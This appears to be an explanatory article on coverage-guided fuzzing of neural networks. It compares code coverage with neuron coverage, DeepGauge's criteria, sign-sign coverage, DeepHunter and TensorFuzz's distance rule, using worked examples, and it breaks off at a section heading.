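# Coverage criteria for fuzzing neural networks: using activations to decide when a test input is new

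## Coverage-guided fuzzing and why code coverage says little about a neural network

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, tests software automatically. A tool called a fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and checks for failures. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input exercised, and it keeps any input that exercised something new as a starting point for further alterations. This method has found many serious bugs in ordinary software, and since 2018 researchers have tried to apply it to neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers, driving software and language models. The lines of code that ran are a useful record of what an input exercised in an ordinary program, but they reveal almost nothing about this in a neural network. Researchers have therefore proposed other coverage criteria, which are rules for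 what a set of tests must exercise and for measuring how much of it the tests have exercised so far. Most of these criteria use the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer.

Fuzzing began in 1988. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin-Madison group that started fuzzing, Barton Miller was working on his office computer over a phone line during a thunderstorm when noise on the line put garbage characters into his commands. These characters crashed the programs that read them, including text editors and network utilities. Miller gave his students the problem as a class project, and the one team that succeeded crashed between 25% and 33% of the UNIX utilities it tried.

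Every test needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which testers call an oracle. The students used a very crude one, in which a program fails if it crashes or hangs and otherwise passes. In the textbook's example of what this misses, a Java compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass.

### How coverage guides the search

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Testers can count lines, or they can count branches, the directions that execution takes at each if-statement. A small program with one if-statement shows why a fuzzer would want to know this:

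```
def check(s):        # s is a string of four characters
    if s[0] == "b":
        return 100 / (ord(s[1]) - ord("a"))
    return 0
```

Here `ord` turns a character into its number, so the third line divides by zero and crashes whenever the string begins with "ba". If each character can take 256 values, a fuzzer that draws whole strings at random hits the bug about once in 65,536 tries.

Suppose the fuzzer starts from the string "good" and changes one randomly chosen character at a time. About one mutant in 1,024 will be "bood". It doesn't crash the program, but it takes the other branch of the if-statement for the first time, so branch coverage rises and the fuzzer keeps it. The crash is then one change away instead of two. The whole search takes about three thousand tries, including those the fuzzer still spends on "good" after finding "bood".

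The general procedure is a loop:

1. Choose an input from the corpus, the collection of inputs that the fuzzer has kept. At the start it holds only a few "seeds" that the tester supplies.
2. Mutate the input, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a character or adding noise to an image.
3. Run the system on the mutated input and record what it exercised.
4. Check the objective function, the test that decides whether the input has exposed a fault. If it has, save the input for the tester.
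5. Compare the input's coverage with everything seen so far. If it adds something, put the input in the corpus; if not, drop it.
6. Go back to the first step, until time runs out or the tester has enough bugs.

The objective function and the coverage check are separate, so an input can satisfy one without satisfying the other. In the program above, the string "bood" adds coverage without exposing a fault. The string "baod" crashes the program, but it adds no coverage because it takes the same branch as "bood".

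Real fuzzers record more than single branches. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a widely used fuzzer first released in 2013, keeps a mutant if it causes a new transition between pieces of code, because, according to its documentation, blind mutation is very unlikely to reach certain paths through a program. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026) describes how AFL's successor divides the program into basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from beginning to end, and counts how often execution passes from one block to another. If block C followed block B three times, the table holds the entry "B→C, 3". Two runs with the same table count as equivalent, however much their inputs differ. A coverage measure is therefore a way of choosing which runs to treat as the same, and for ordinary programs the structure of the code already provides a reasonable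 way to do this.

How much this helps depends on the program. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of university course notes, takes a program that checks four characters separately and fails only on "bad!". A random four-byte input has one chance in 2^32, about 4.3 billion, of triggering the fault, whereas the notes estimate that even a naive guided fuzzer needs only some thousands of mutations. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, an online textbook with runnable code, tries a similar program with four nested checks. After 30,000 inputs its blind fuzzer had reached two statements and its guided fuzzer four. The guided fuzzer's corpus read "good", "bo", "baof", "bad4u", which is a neat picture of progress, though it also stops one character short of the crash. (This fuzzer makes several random changes at once, which probably slows it down.)

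The same course notes then change their program to compare all four characters with "bad!" in one operation. The bug and the input that triggers it are unchanged, but there are now only two paths, one for "bad!" and one for everything else. Partial matches such as "bood" and "badx" take the same path as "good", so the guided fuzzer does no better than a random one. Coverage guidance depends on the code splitting the route to a bug into steps small enough for random mutation to find, and on the coverage record including each step.

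### What happens on a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input, and an activation vector lists the activations of a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. In a classifier, the last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives good answers on example data.

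In code, a very small network that sorts inputs into "car" and "face" needs two lines:

```
hidden = relu(W1 @ x)
logits = W2 @ hidden
```

The symbol `@` stands for matrix multiplication, which computes all the weighted sums of a layer at once. Suppose the input x has two numbers, the hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the logits are the first hidden activation for "car" and twice the second for "face". Three inputs then give:

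| Input | Hidden activation vector | Logits (car, face) | Answer | Lines run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | car | both |
| (3.1, 2) | (4.2, 0) | (4.2, 0) | car | both |
| (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | face | both |

The first input already brings line coverage to 100%. The third input produces a different answer through a different hidden neuron, but line coverage stays at 100%.

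Full-sized networks behave much the same. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested fifteen networks on tasks that included reading handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malicious files. For most of the systems, a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage, so a fuzzer guided by code coverage would gain nothing from further inputs. The same input gave less than 10% neuron coverage, a measure the paper introduced for the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. This shows that much of the network stayed below the threshold, but the figure depends on the threshold chosen, and it does not by itself show that activating those neurons would expose faults.

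The software that multiplies matrices is full of if-statements, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out that many of these branches depend on the sizes of the matrices. The network's design fixes the sizes, so the branches mostly go the same way whatever numbers the input contains. Their paper, *TensorFuzz*, which presents the tool that brought the coverage-guided loop to networks, cautiously concludes that an existing fuzzer such as AFL may fail to find a network's interesting behaviour. This conclusion rests on how networks are built, as the experiments compare TensorFuzz with random search and don't include AFL. It is consistent with the figure from Pei and colleagues, and it is hard to see what would make branch coverage differ much between inputs.

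A programmer writes a program's rules as code, so a faulty rule usually sits on some line, and a test that never runs that line cannot expose it. A neural network's rules are in its weights, and every input passes through the same code that applies them. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier of cars and faces in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, though they warn that real neurons do not always correspond to such tidy features. Ordinary test photographs will rarely activate both neurons strongly, so if the network mistakes a clown's red nose for part of a car, routine testing is unlikely to reveal it. They compare this to a program that fails only on the input 0xdeadbeef, one value among billions. As with the four-character comparison, a fuzzer that tracked lines of code could get partway to a failing image and have no reason to keep it, because the image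 would run no new lines.

A useful criterion has to treat some different activation vectors as the same, much as AFL does with different inputs that produce the same transitions. Odena and Goodfellow considered counting every new activation vector as new coverage, but rejected the idea because most inputs would trivially qualify. In the table above, (3.1, 2) would be added to the corpus for moving one activation from 4 to 4.2. This would break the loop at its fifth step, because the corpus would fill with near-copies and the fuzzer would have no basis for preferring one mutant to another. The loop also breaks there if nothing counts as new, since the corpus never grows beyond the seeds and the fuzzer keeps mutating the same few inputs.

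Program coverage offers only limited help in choosing the threshold at which a neuron counts as active. ReLU looks a little like an if-statement because it outputs either zero or a positive number, and a tester could record which of these each neuron has produced. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) points out that activations are continuous and that neurons in a layer work together, so a neuron is a poor counterpart of a statement. A neuron that falls below the tester's threshold can still influence the network's answer, unlike a statement that did not run.

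### Steering a fuzzer and judging a test suite

Coverage has two uses, and people tend to discuss them together. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the "dual purpose" of coverage criteria, which measure whether testing has been adequate and give feedback that steers it. A fuzzer uses this feedback to decide whether to keep each mutant. A person uses coverage to judge the thoroughness of a finished test suite, the set of inputs on which a system is tested, or to decide whether it is better than another suite.

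A coverage measure can be good for judging a test suite but bad for guiding a fuzzer, or the reverse. For the program that compares four characters at once, line coverage judges a test suite quite well, because the report shows that the line containing the fault never ran, and a tester who reads it can write the missing test. But line coverage is useless for steering a fuzzer towards that line. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They criticise a recent criterion for neural networks because it gives testers no point at which to stop, but they accept that a tool could still generate useful tests by increasing the criterion's value. Code coverage does neither job on a neural network, because it stays flat during fuzzing and gives a suite of one image the same full score as a suite of ten thousand.

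Both jobs also depend on the idea that tests which exercise more of a system will find more faults. Guo and colleagues call this an underlying assumption of the field. It is questionable even for ordinary software. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) notes that the link between structural coverage and fault-finding has long been disputed, and that industry uses such measures anyway because they are cheap and straightforward.

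For judging, Kim and colleagues hold that a coverage measure needs certain formal properties, all of which ordinary code coverage has:

- Monotonicity: adding tests never lowers coverage. If a suite runs 80 of a program's 100 lines, one more test may leave the count at 80 or raise it, but cannot bring it down to 79.
- Order independence: coverage does not depend on the order in which the tests run. Running "good" and then "bood" covers the same lines as running "bood" and then "good".
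- A known upper bound: the tester knows in advance what full coverage would be. A program of 100 lines has at most 100 lines to cover.

In symbols, a measure f is monotonic if f(X) ≤ f(Y) whenever the suite Y contains every test in the suite X. Code coverage has all of these properties because of how testers calculate it. They take a fixed list of lines, tick each line that at least one test has run, and divide the number of ticks by the length of the list. A later test cannot remove a tick, the order of the tests does not change the total, and the number of ticks cannot exceed the length of the list. Any criterion for networks that ticks items off a fixed list has the same properties. A criterion that measures distances or spread may not, so its designer has to check.

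The properties matter less for steering a fuzzer. It can run without knowing the maximum, because it only compares each mutant with what came before. Its corpus depends on order even with plain code coverage. If two mutants reach the same new line, the fuzzer keeps whichever came first and drops the other. The coverage total is the same either way, so order doesn't affect a tester's comparison of two suites. If a criterion compares each new activation vector with the ones already kept, the total may depend on order too, because what the fuzzer kept early can affect what counts later.

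A tester who wants to fuzz a network therefore has to decide which differences between activations count as new, whereas an ordinary program's code already provides such a rule. The tester's rule must be coarse enough to ignore the change from 4 to 4.2 but fine enough to detect the clown.

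## DeepXplore and DeepGauge: counting which neurons have been active

In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the first rule researchers tried for deciding when a test input is new. It counts active neurons much as line coverage counts executed lines. Over the next two years, other groups made the count finer, extended it to pairs and patterns of neurons, and built a fuzzer around it. Later researchers tested whether these counts track faults and applied them to language models, but the definitions date from this period.

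Take a network with a set N of neurons, a test suite T and a threshold t, and write out(n, x) for the activation of neuron n on input x. Then:

```
neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|
```

The vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x" instead of "for at least one x", which must be a slip, because extra tests could then lower coverage but never raise it. In the paper's experiments, a neuron counts as covered if at least one input activates it, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the measure the same way.

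The tester chooses the threshold t. At t = 0, a ReLU neuron counts as active whenever its output is positive. For their comparison with code coverage, Pei and colleagues used 0.75, and in some networks they first rescaled each layer so that its lowest activation became 0 and its highest 1. In a layer with activations of 1, 2 and 5, the rescaled values are 0, 0.25 and 1, so only the third neuron exceeds the threshold. It would still do so if all three activations were ten times smaller, because the rescaled values depend only on how the activations in a layer compare with each other.

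With this threshold, ten random inputs covered less than 34% of the neurons in each of the fifteen networks. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, together covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5, all small classifiers. Coverage varies greatly with the threshold. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reports 100% coverage for a LeNet-1 at t = 0 and 61.9% at t = 0.2.

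### Checking networks against one another

Neuron coverage does not measure whether an answer is right, so DeepXplore needs a separate objective function. The tester supplies several networks for the same task and an unlabelled input on which they all agree. DeepXplore then alters the input until one network gives a different answer. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road, but on a slightly darker copy it steered right, into the guardrail.

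DeepXplore does not mutate inputs at random as a fuzzer does. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen quantity, and then changes the pixels in the direction that increases it. The quantity is:

```
(sum of F_i(x)[c] over all networks i except j)  −  λ1 · F_j(x)[c]  +  λ2 · f_n(x)
```

Here c is the class that all the networks gave the original input, and F_i(x)[c] is the probability that network i gives to that class. The sum keeps most networks predicting c, and the λ1 term pushes one randomly chosen network, j, away from it. In the last term, f_n(x) is the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet, so a larger λ2 puts more weight on coverage. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that made the networks disagree.

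This spares the tester from labelling images by hand. But a disagreement shows only that at least one network is wrong, and the method misses mistakes that all the networks share. The networks also have to differ enough for the method to find disagreements. When Pei and colleagues compared two versions of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by a single image, they found no disagreement in 1,000 iterations.

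Pei and colleagues also ran DeepXplore on MNIST three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They still count this as a success, because the average "diversity" of the tests rose by 7% to 30%, and many disagreements can share one cause. However, they measured diversity as the total pixel change between each test and its starting image, and two tests can both differ greatly from their starting images and still expose the same fault.

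### DeepGauge's finer counts

Neuron coverage ignores everything about an activation except whether it passed the threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed five criteria that record more. They first run the training data through the network and note each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They expect ordinary inputs to stay within this range and unusual ones to leave it sometimes, and they think faults could lie on either side. The five criteria are:

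- k-multisection neuron coverage: divide each neuron's training range into k equal sections, and take the share of all sections that at least one test has hit.
- Neuron boundary coverage: each neuron has one region below its training range and one above it; take the share of these regions that at least one test has reached.
- Strong neuron activation coverage: the same, but only for the regions above.
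- Top-k neuron coverage: the share of neurons that at least one test has put among the k most active in their layer.
- Top-k neuron patterns: for each test, list the k most active neurons in every layer, and count how many different lists the suite produces.

Suppose a layer has three ReLU neurons, A, B and C, and the tester runs four inputs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
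| Input 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Input 2 | 3.8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Input 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Input 4 | 4.6 | 0 | 5.2 |

The criteria give:

| Criterion | What the four inputs cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | A, B, C | 3/3 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 1 | A, C | 2/3 |
| k-multisection, k = 4 | two sections of A, one of B, one of C | 4/12 |
| Neuron boundary | above A, above C, below C | 3/6 |
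| Strong neuron activation | above A, above C | 2/3 |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 2 | A, B, C | 3/3 |
| Top-k neuron patterns, k = 2 | {A, C} and {A, B} | 2 patterns |

Input 2 is nearly a copy of input 1 and adds nothing under any of these settings. With k = 1,000, one of the two values that Ma and colleagues used, each section of A's range would be 0.004 wide, and input 2 would count as new. Input 4 drives A and C higher than any training input did. It adds nothing to neuron coverage after the first three inputs, but it increases strong neuron activation coverage.

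Neuron boundary coverage can reach at most 4/6 here. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so no test can go below the training ranges of A and B.

Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of the 10,000 MNIST test images, then added 10,000 adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Examples made with one method raised LeNet-4's neuron boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and its strong neuron activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They conclude that tests with higher coverage may be more likely to find defects. But the second suite was twice as large, and adding tests cannot lower these percentages, so another 10,000 ordinary images might have produced part of the rise. Examples made with a different method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, left strong neuron activation coverage unchanged at 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5, so apparently they pushed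 no additional neurons above their training range.

### Why neuron coverage fills up

Coverage is saturated when it is near its maximum and further tests no longer raise it. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) found that neuron coverage saturates after very few tests. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, each at least 97% accurate, and counted a neuron as active if its output was above zero. With 25 randomly chosen images, neuron coverage was already near its maximum. They had replaced the images' zero-valued pixels with random values between 0 and 0.1, which may have raised coverage, since a pixel of zero adds nothing to a neuron's weighted sum. Still, a tester with 25 such images would get almost the same score as one with thousands, and a fuzzer that started from them could add almost no coverage.

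Starting from nine images, DeepXplore also reached 100% neuron coverage on each of the three LeNet networks in less than eight seconds. This figure excludes the fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. Neuron coverage therefore doesn't saturate immediately in every network.

So few images are enough because a neuron counts as covered once a single image activates it. In a sample that Pei and colleagues took, an MNIST image activated about 84 of LeNet-5's 268 neurons, or 31%. If every neuron responded to a random 31% of images, one image would leave 69% of the neurons uncovered, two would leave 0.69², or 48%, and 25 would leave 0.69²⁵, about 0.01%. Real neurons vary in how often they respond, and one that responds to only 1% of images has a 78% chance of still being uncovered after 25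 images.

The underlying cause is that the criterion treats each neuron separately. If a neuron is either on or off, n neurons give a fuzzer only n targets, and a single input can hit many of them. The same neurons can form up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. In the table above, input 3 turns on all three neurons and completes neuron coverage alone, though the four inputs together produce only two of the eight possible patterns. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons and therefore 52 targets, but up to 2⁵², about 4.5 quadrillion, patterns. (A trained network probably cannot produce all of them.)

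Neuron coverage can miss the clown example that Pei and colleagues used to motivate it. Ordinary portraits activate the neuron for noses, and red cars activate the neuron for red. Once a test suite contains both, a clown with a red nose adds nothing to neuron coverage, even though the combination makes the network fail. The k-multisection criterion has many more targets and so takes longer to fill, but it can miss the same combination because it also measures each neuron separately.

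### Whole patterns and pairs of neurons

Counting whole patterns would detect the clown, but it can make nearly every input count as new. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, through the classifiers VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Each network produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns. A top-1 pattern records only the most active neuron in each layer, which is the coarsest setting (k = 1), but VGG-19 has 25 layers and ResNet-50 has 176, so there are very many possible combinations. When Ma and colleagues added 5,000 slightly altered adversarial images, ResNet-50's count rose to 9,998. A fuzzer that used this criterion would keep nearly every mutant of this kind.

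The count is more selective on small networks. The 10,000 MNIST test images produced only 76 top-1 patterns on LeNet-1, though they produced 3,716 with k = 3. Ma and colleagues consider it an advantage that most inputs have distinct patterns when k suits the network. This may help to describe a data set, but it doesn't help a fuzzer, which would treat most inputs as new. In TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow addressed this problem by counting an activation vector as new only if it is far enough from the earlier ones.

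Sun and colleagues chose pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers as targets, a level between single neurons and whole patterns. They adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule that NASA developed for testing safety-critical software. When a decision depends on several conditions, MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision independently. For the decision "a or b", a tester can start with both false, then make only a true, then only b. The aviation standard DO-178C requires this kind of coverage, as Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 version of the work.

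In the network version, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next is the decision. Two inputs achieve sign-sign coverage of the pair if:

1. the first neuron is on for one input and off for the other;
2. every other neuron in its layer stays on or stays off;
3. the second neuron also switches between on and off.

Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must be active for one of the two inputs, but full neuron coverage does not imply full sign-sign coverage.

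Two inputs can satisfy sign-sign coverage for a neuron and one in the next layer even when a different neuron made the second one switch, because the criterion keeps the other neurons' on/off states fixed but lets their values change. Sun and colleagues give an example with a layer of three neurons whose weighted sums are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input and −1, 2 and −1 for another. They count a sum of exactly zero as on, so only the first neuron switches. A neuron in the next layer multiplies the three activations by 2, −7 and 1. Its sum goes from 0.8 to −14, so it switches off and the pair is covered. But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, which stayed on while its activation rose from 0 to 2.

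The criterion takes a lot of computation partly because there are so many pairs. One of the ten MNIST networks has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 152 neurons to cover but 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs between the hidden layers alone. Covering a pair also requires two inputs that leave the rest of a layer unswitched, and random mutation is unlikely to find them. Sun and colleagues instead fixed which neurons were on for a given input. This turns the network into a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a solver can use to search for the nearest suitable second input. Each call to the solver took between half a second and one second on a laptop, so at one call per pair, this network would take at least about 24 minutes.

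Across the ten networks, this search achieved 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. The solver looked for the smallest change that would cover each pair, so the adversarial examples may be partly due to the search method. For a much larger ImageNet classifier, Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups and used a faster but less reliable search. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left sign-sign coverage out of its main experiments because of its "huge costs".

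### DeepHunter: putting the criteria into a fuzzer

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is a coverage-guided fuzzer that lets the tester choose among six criteria: neuron coverage, DeepGauge's criteria except top-k patterns, and a bottom-k criterion that tracks the least active neurons. Networks process many images at once, so the corpus consists of batches, and DeepHunter keeps a new batch if the batch as a whole adds coverage.

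DeepHunter needs only one network. It assumes that a mutant shows the same thing as the image it came from, so it counts the mutant as a fault if the network's prediction changes. Mutations must therefore preserve the image's meaning. Four of the fuzzer's eight transformations change pixel values (brightness, contrast, blur and noise), and the other four move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). An image and its descendants can undergo only one transformation from the second group, because several in a row might make the picture unrecognisable.

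DeepHunter lets pixel changes build up over several mutations, within a limit. If the fraction of pixels that differ from the original is less than α, those pixels may change by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must change by less than β × 255, where 255 is the largest pixel value. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, a mutant of a 784-pixel MNIST image could have up to 15 pixels changed by any amount, or any number of pixels each changed by less than 51. If the image has been rotated or shifted, DeepHunter compares the mutant with the rotated or shifted original, so that the pixels line up. These limits make it likely that the image keeps its meaning, but they don't guarantee it.

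To choose the next batch, DeepHunter favours those it has mutated least. A batch B that it has already chosen f(B) times gets the probability

```
P(B) = 1 − f(B)/γ,  but never less than p_min
```

where the tester sets γ and p_min. With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.1, a new batch has probability 1, a batch chosen five times has 0.75, and from the eighteenth time on it stays at 0.1. Within a batch, images that are still far from the pixel limit get more mutants.

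Xie and colleagues also had to keep the corpus from filling with near-copies. They divide each neuron's values into buckets and count a mutant as new only if at least one of its values falls into a bucket that no earlier input has hit. AFL similarly groups loop counts into buckets.

After 24 hours of fuzzing on each of seven networks, k-multisection coverage had risen from an average of 28.8% to 75.8%, but neuron coverage had risen only from 28.3% to 33.9%. The worst case was ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Its neuron coverage rose from 7.5% to 10.8%, and after 24 batches no mutant raised it further. Coverage was still far from its maximum, but the corpus stopped growing, as it would at saturation. Every new mutant was then one transformation away from an image already in the corpus, and a single conservative transformation rarely caused a misclassification. DeepHunter found no faults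 in this run, but with each of the other five criteria it found between 6,100 and 7,900 failing images on the same network.

On LeNet-4, neuron coverage led to 4,700 failing images, more than any other criterion. Over all seven networks, however, it led to the fewest, with 19,500, compared with 34,600 for k-multisection coverage and between 49,000 and 54,200 for each of the other four. These figures don't include a comparison with unguided fuzzing, and many of the images may fail for the same reason. Bottom-k coverage had the highest total, though it is hard to see why the least active neurons would be the best guide to faults. Perhaps much of the benefit comes simply from keeping enough mutants for changes to accumulate.

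## TensorFuzz: an input is new if its activations are far from all earlier ones

DeepHunter reused criteria that other researchers had designed mainly to measure how thorough a test suite is. Also in 2018, Odena and Goodfellow at Google Brain designed one specifically to steer a fuzzer. Their tool, TensorFuzz, stores the activation vector of every input it keeps. A mutant adds coverage only if its vector is more than a set distance, L, from every stored vector. Later researchers call the number of stored vectors cluster-based coverage.

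### What a coverage check has to do

The purpose of the check is to detect when the network enters a state it has not been in before, since the ordinary test data may have missed faults there. Odena and Goodfellow also wanted the check to be:

- fast, and so probably simple, because a fuzzer has to run it on every mutant;
- general, so that testers can use it on many kinds of network without special adaptations;
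- hard to exhaust, because a check that fills up early covers little of what the network can do;
- rewarding of small steps, so that each gain in coverage brings the fuzzer closer to further gains.

They thought none of the existing criteria met all of these requirements. About 25 images are enough to reach full neuron coverage, and the version they describe applies only to ReLU neurons. Full sign-sign coverage is harder to reach, but the criterion is less general. It must be modified for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights all over an image, and there is no obvious way to extend it to attention, the central mechanism in today's language models. It also assumes that neurons are arranged in a simple sequence of layers, which many modern designs do not have.

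TensorFuzz's objection to neuron boundary coverage is weaker. It suggests that a few examples would reach full coverage, because the criterion treats each neuron separately, as neuron coverage does. But in the DeepGauge experiments, 10,000 test images left most of LeNet-4's boundary regions uncovered. A better objection might be that the criterion ignores activations inside a neuron's training range.

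### Why every distinct vector cannot count

Counting every distinct activation vector as new coverage would be fast, general and impossible to exhaust in practice, but nearly every mutant would qualify, including the earlier input that moved one activation from 4 to 4.2. Activations are usually 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits, so a difference in the last digit of a single activation makes two vectors distinct. A mutator that adds noise to every pixel will nearly always cause such a difference.

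After 10,000 mutants, the fuzzer would therefore have a corpus of about 10,000 inputs and a coverage count of about 10,000, so the count would only measure the number of tests. A suite of 10,000 faintly noisy copies of one handwritten 7 would score as well as a suite of 10,000 different digits, so the count could not be used to judge a suite. It also could not guide a fuzzer, because keeping every mutant without checking its activations would produce about the same corpus.

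Exact comparison can even make one input count as new twice. Graphics processors may add up a long list of numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding drops the 1, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Differences inside a network are usually much smaller, but any difference makes two activation vectors distinct.

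Even a fuzzer that keeps every input can mutate inputs it has already mutated, so noise builds up over many rounds and the inputs drift away from the seeds. This drift could explain part of TensorFuzz's success.

### The distance rule

Odena and Goodfellow replaced the test for a distinct vector with a test for a distant one:

```
stored = []                      # vectors of the inputs kept so far

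for each mutated input x:
    v = activation vector of the chosen layer on x
    if stored is empty, or distance(v, nearest vector in stored) > L:
        add v to stored
        add x to the corpus
    if objective(x):
        save x as a failing test
```

TensorFuzz uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance. For vectors v and w, this is the square root of (v₁ − w₁)² + (v₂ − w₂)² + …, with one term for each neuron. TensorFuzz only needs to check the nearest stored vector, because if that one is more than L away, so are all the others.

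Take a layer of two neurons, set L = 1, and run five inputs:

| Input | Activation vector | Distance to nearest stored vector | Exact counting | Distance rule | Neuron coverage, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | nothing stored yet | keep | keep | 0/2 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5, from input 1 | keep | drop | 2/2 |
| 3 | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.3, from input 1 | keep | keep | 2/2 |
| 4 | (1.2, 1.0) | 0.5, from input 3 | keep | drop | 2/2 |
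| 5 | (0.3, 1.5) | 1.35, from input 3 | keep | keep | 2/2 |

Exact counting keeps all five inputs. The distance rule keeps inputs 1, 3 and 5, and drops inputs 2 and 4 as near-copies. The only rise in neuron coverage comes from input 2, after which coverage is full, so a fuzzer that relied on it would drop inputs 3, 4 and 5.

TensorFuzz compares a new vector only with the ones it has kept. If the fifth vector had been (0.3, 1.2), it would have counted as new because it is more than 1 from inputs 1 and 3. It is only 0.8 from input 2, but that input was dropped. The inputs TensorFuzz keeps can therefore depend on the order in which they arrive.

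Unlike neuron coverage, the distance rule considers all of a layer's neurons together, so it can count the clown with the red nose as new. If the neurons for noses and for red give (5, 0) on a portrait, (0, 5) on a red car and (5, 5) on the clown, the clown's vector is 5 away from each of the others. With any L below 5, the fuzzer would keep the clown and could then mutate it.

The rule is also hard to exhaust, for a geometric reason. Any two stored vectors are more than L apart, so balls of radius L/2 around them cannot overlap, and only so many such balls fit into a limited space. If the network has d tracked neurons and all its activation vectors lie within a distance R of some central point, then

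```
number of stored vectors ≤ (1 + 2R/L)^d
```

For ten logits with R = 10 and L = 1, the limit is 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion. A real network probably reaches only a small part of this space, and nobody knows in advance how large that part is, so the count has no useful maximum to judge a finished test suite against.

The fuzzer can reach a distant activation in small steps, as long as each step exceeds L. Suppose a fault appears only when an activation passes 10, the seed's activation is 0, and one mutation can raise it by at most 1.5. Mutating only the seed will never trigger the fault. With L = 1, the fuzzer can keep a mutant at 1.2, mutate it to reach 2.4, and continue until the activation passes 10. But the rule doesn't use any information about where faults lie, so the fuzzer keeps inputs that move away from the stored vectors in any direction. In a layer with many neurons, a great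 many of those directions lead to no fault.

### Finding the nearest vector quickly

An exact search would compare each mutant's vector with every stored one. With 10,000 stored vectors of ten logits each, that means 100,000 subtractions and squarings per mutant, and that number grows with the size of the corpus and the layer. TensorFuzz instead uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, through the open-source library FLANN. Such methods organise the stored vectors so that the program can search a few promising groups and skip the rest. They are much faster on large collections, but they sometimes miss the nearest vector and return another nearby one.

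The only mistake this can cause is keeping a mutant that is close to something stored. If the search returns a vector within L, the mutant is close to a stored vector, and the fuzzer is right to drop it. If the search returns a vector farther away than L, it may have missed one within L, in which case the fuzzer keeps a near-copy. For input 4 in the table, a search that returned input 1 would give a distance of 1.56 instead of 0.5, and the fuzzer would count the old state as new.

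Odena and Goodfellow point out that the fuzzer only has to check whether any stored vector lies within L, without finding the nearest one. A distance-sensitive Bloom filter could make this check faster. An ordinary Bloom filter is a compact table that records which items a program has already processed, but it sometimes reports a new item as already recorded. The distance-sensitive kind checks whether an item is close to a recorded one, and it would sometimes count new coverage as old. Odena and Goodfellow left the idea for future work.

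Missing a new state seems more harmful to a fuzzer than keeping a near-copy. A near-copy wastes some effort, but a wrongly dropped mutant might have been the only step so far towards a fault, as "bood" was on the way to the crash at "ba". A few wrong rejections might still be acceptable if the check became much faster, since the fuzzer could then try more mutants.

### Which activations to record

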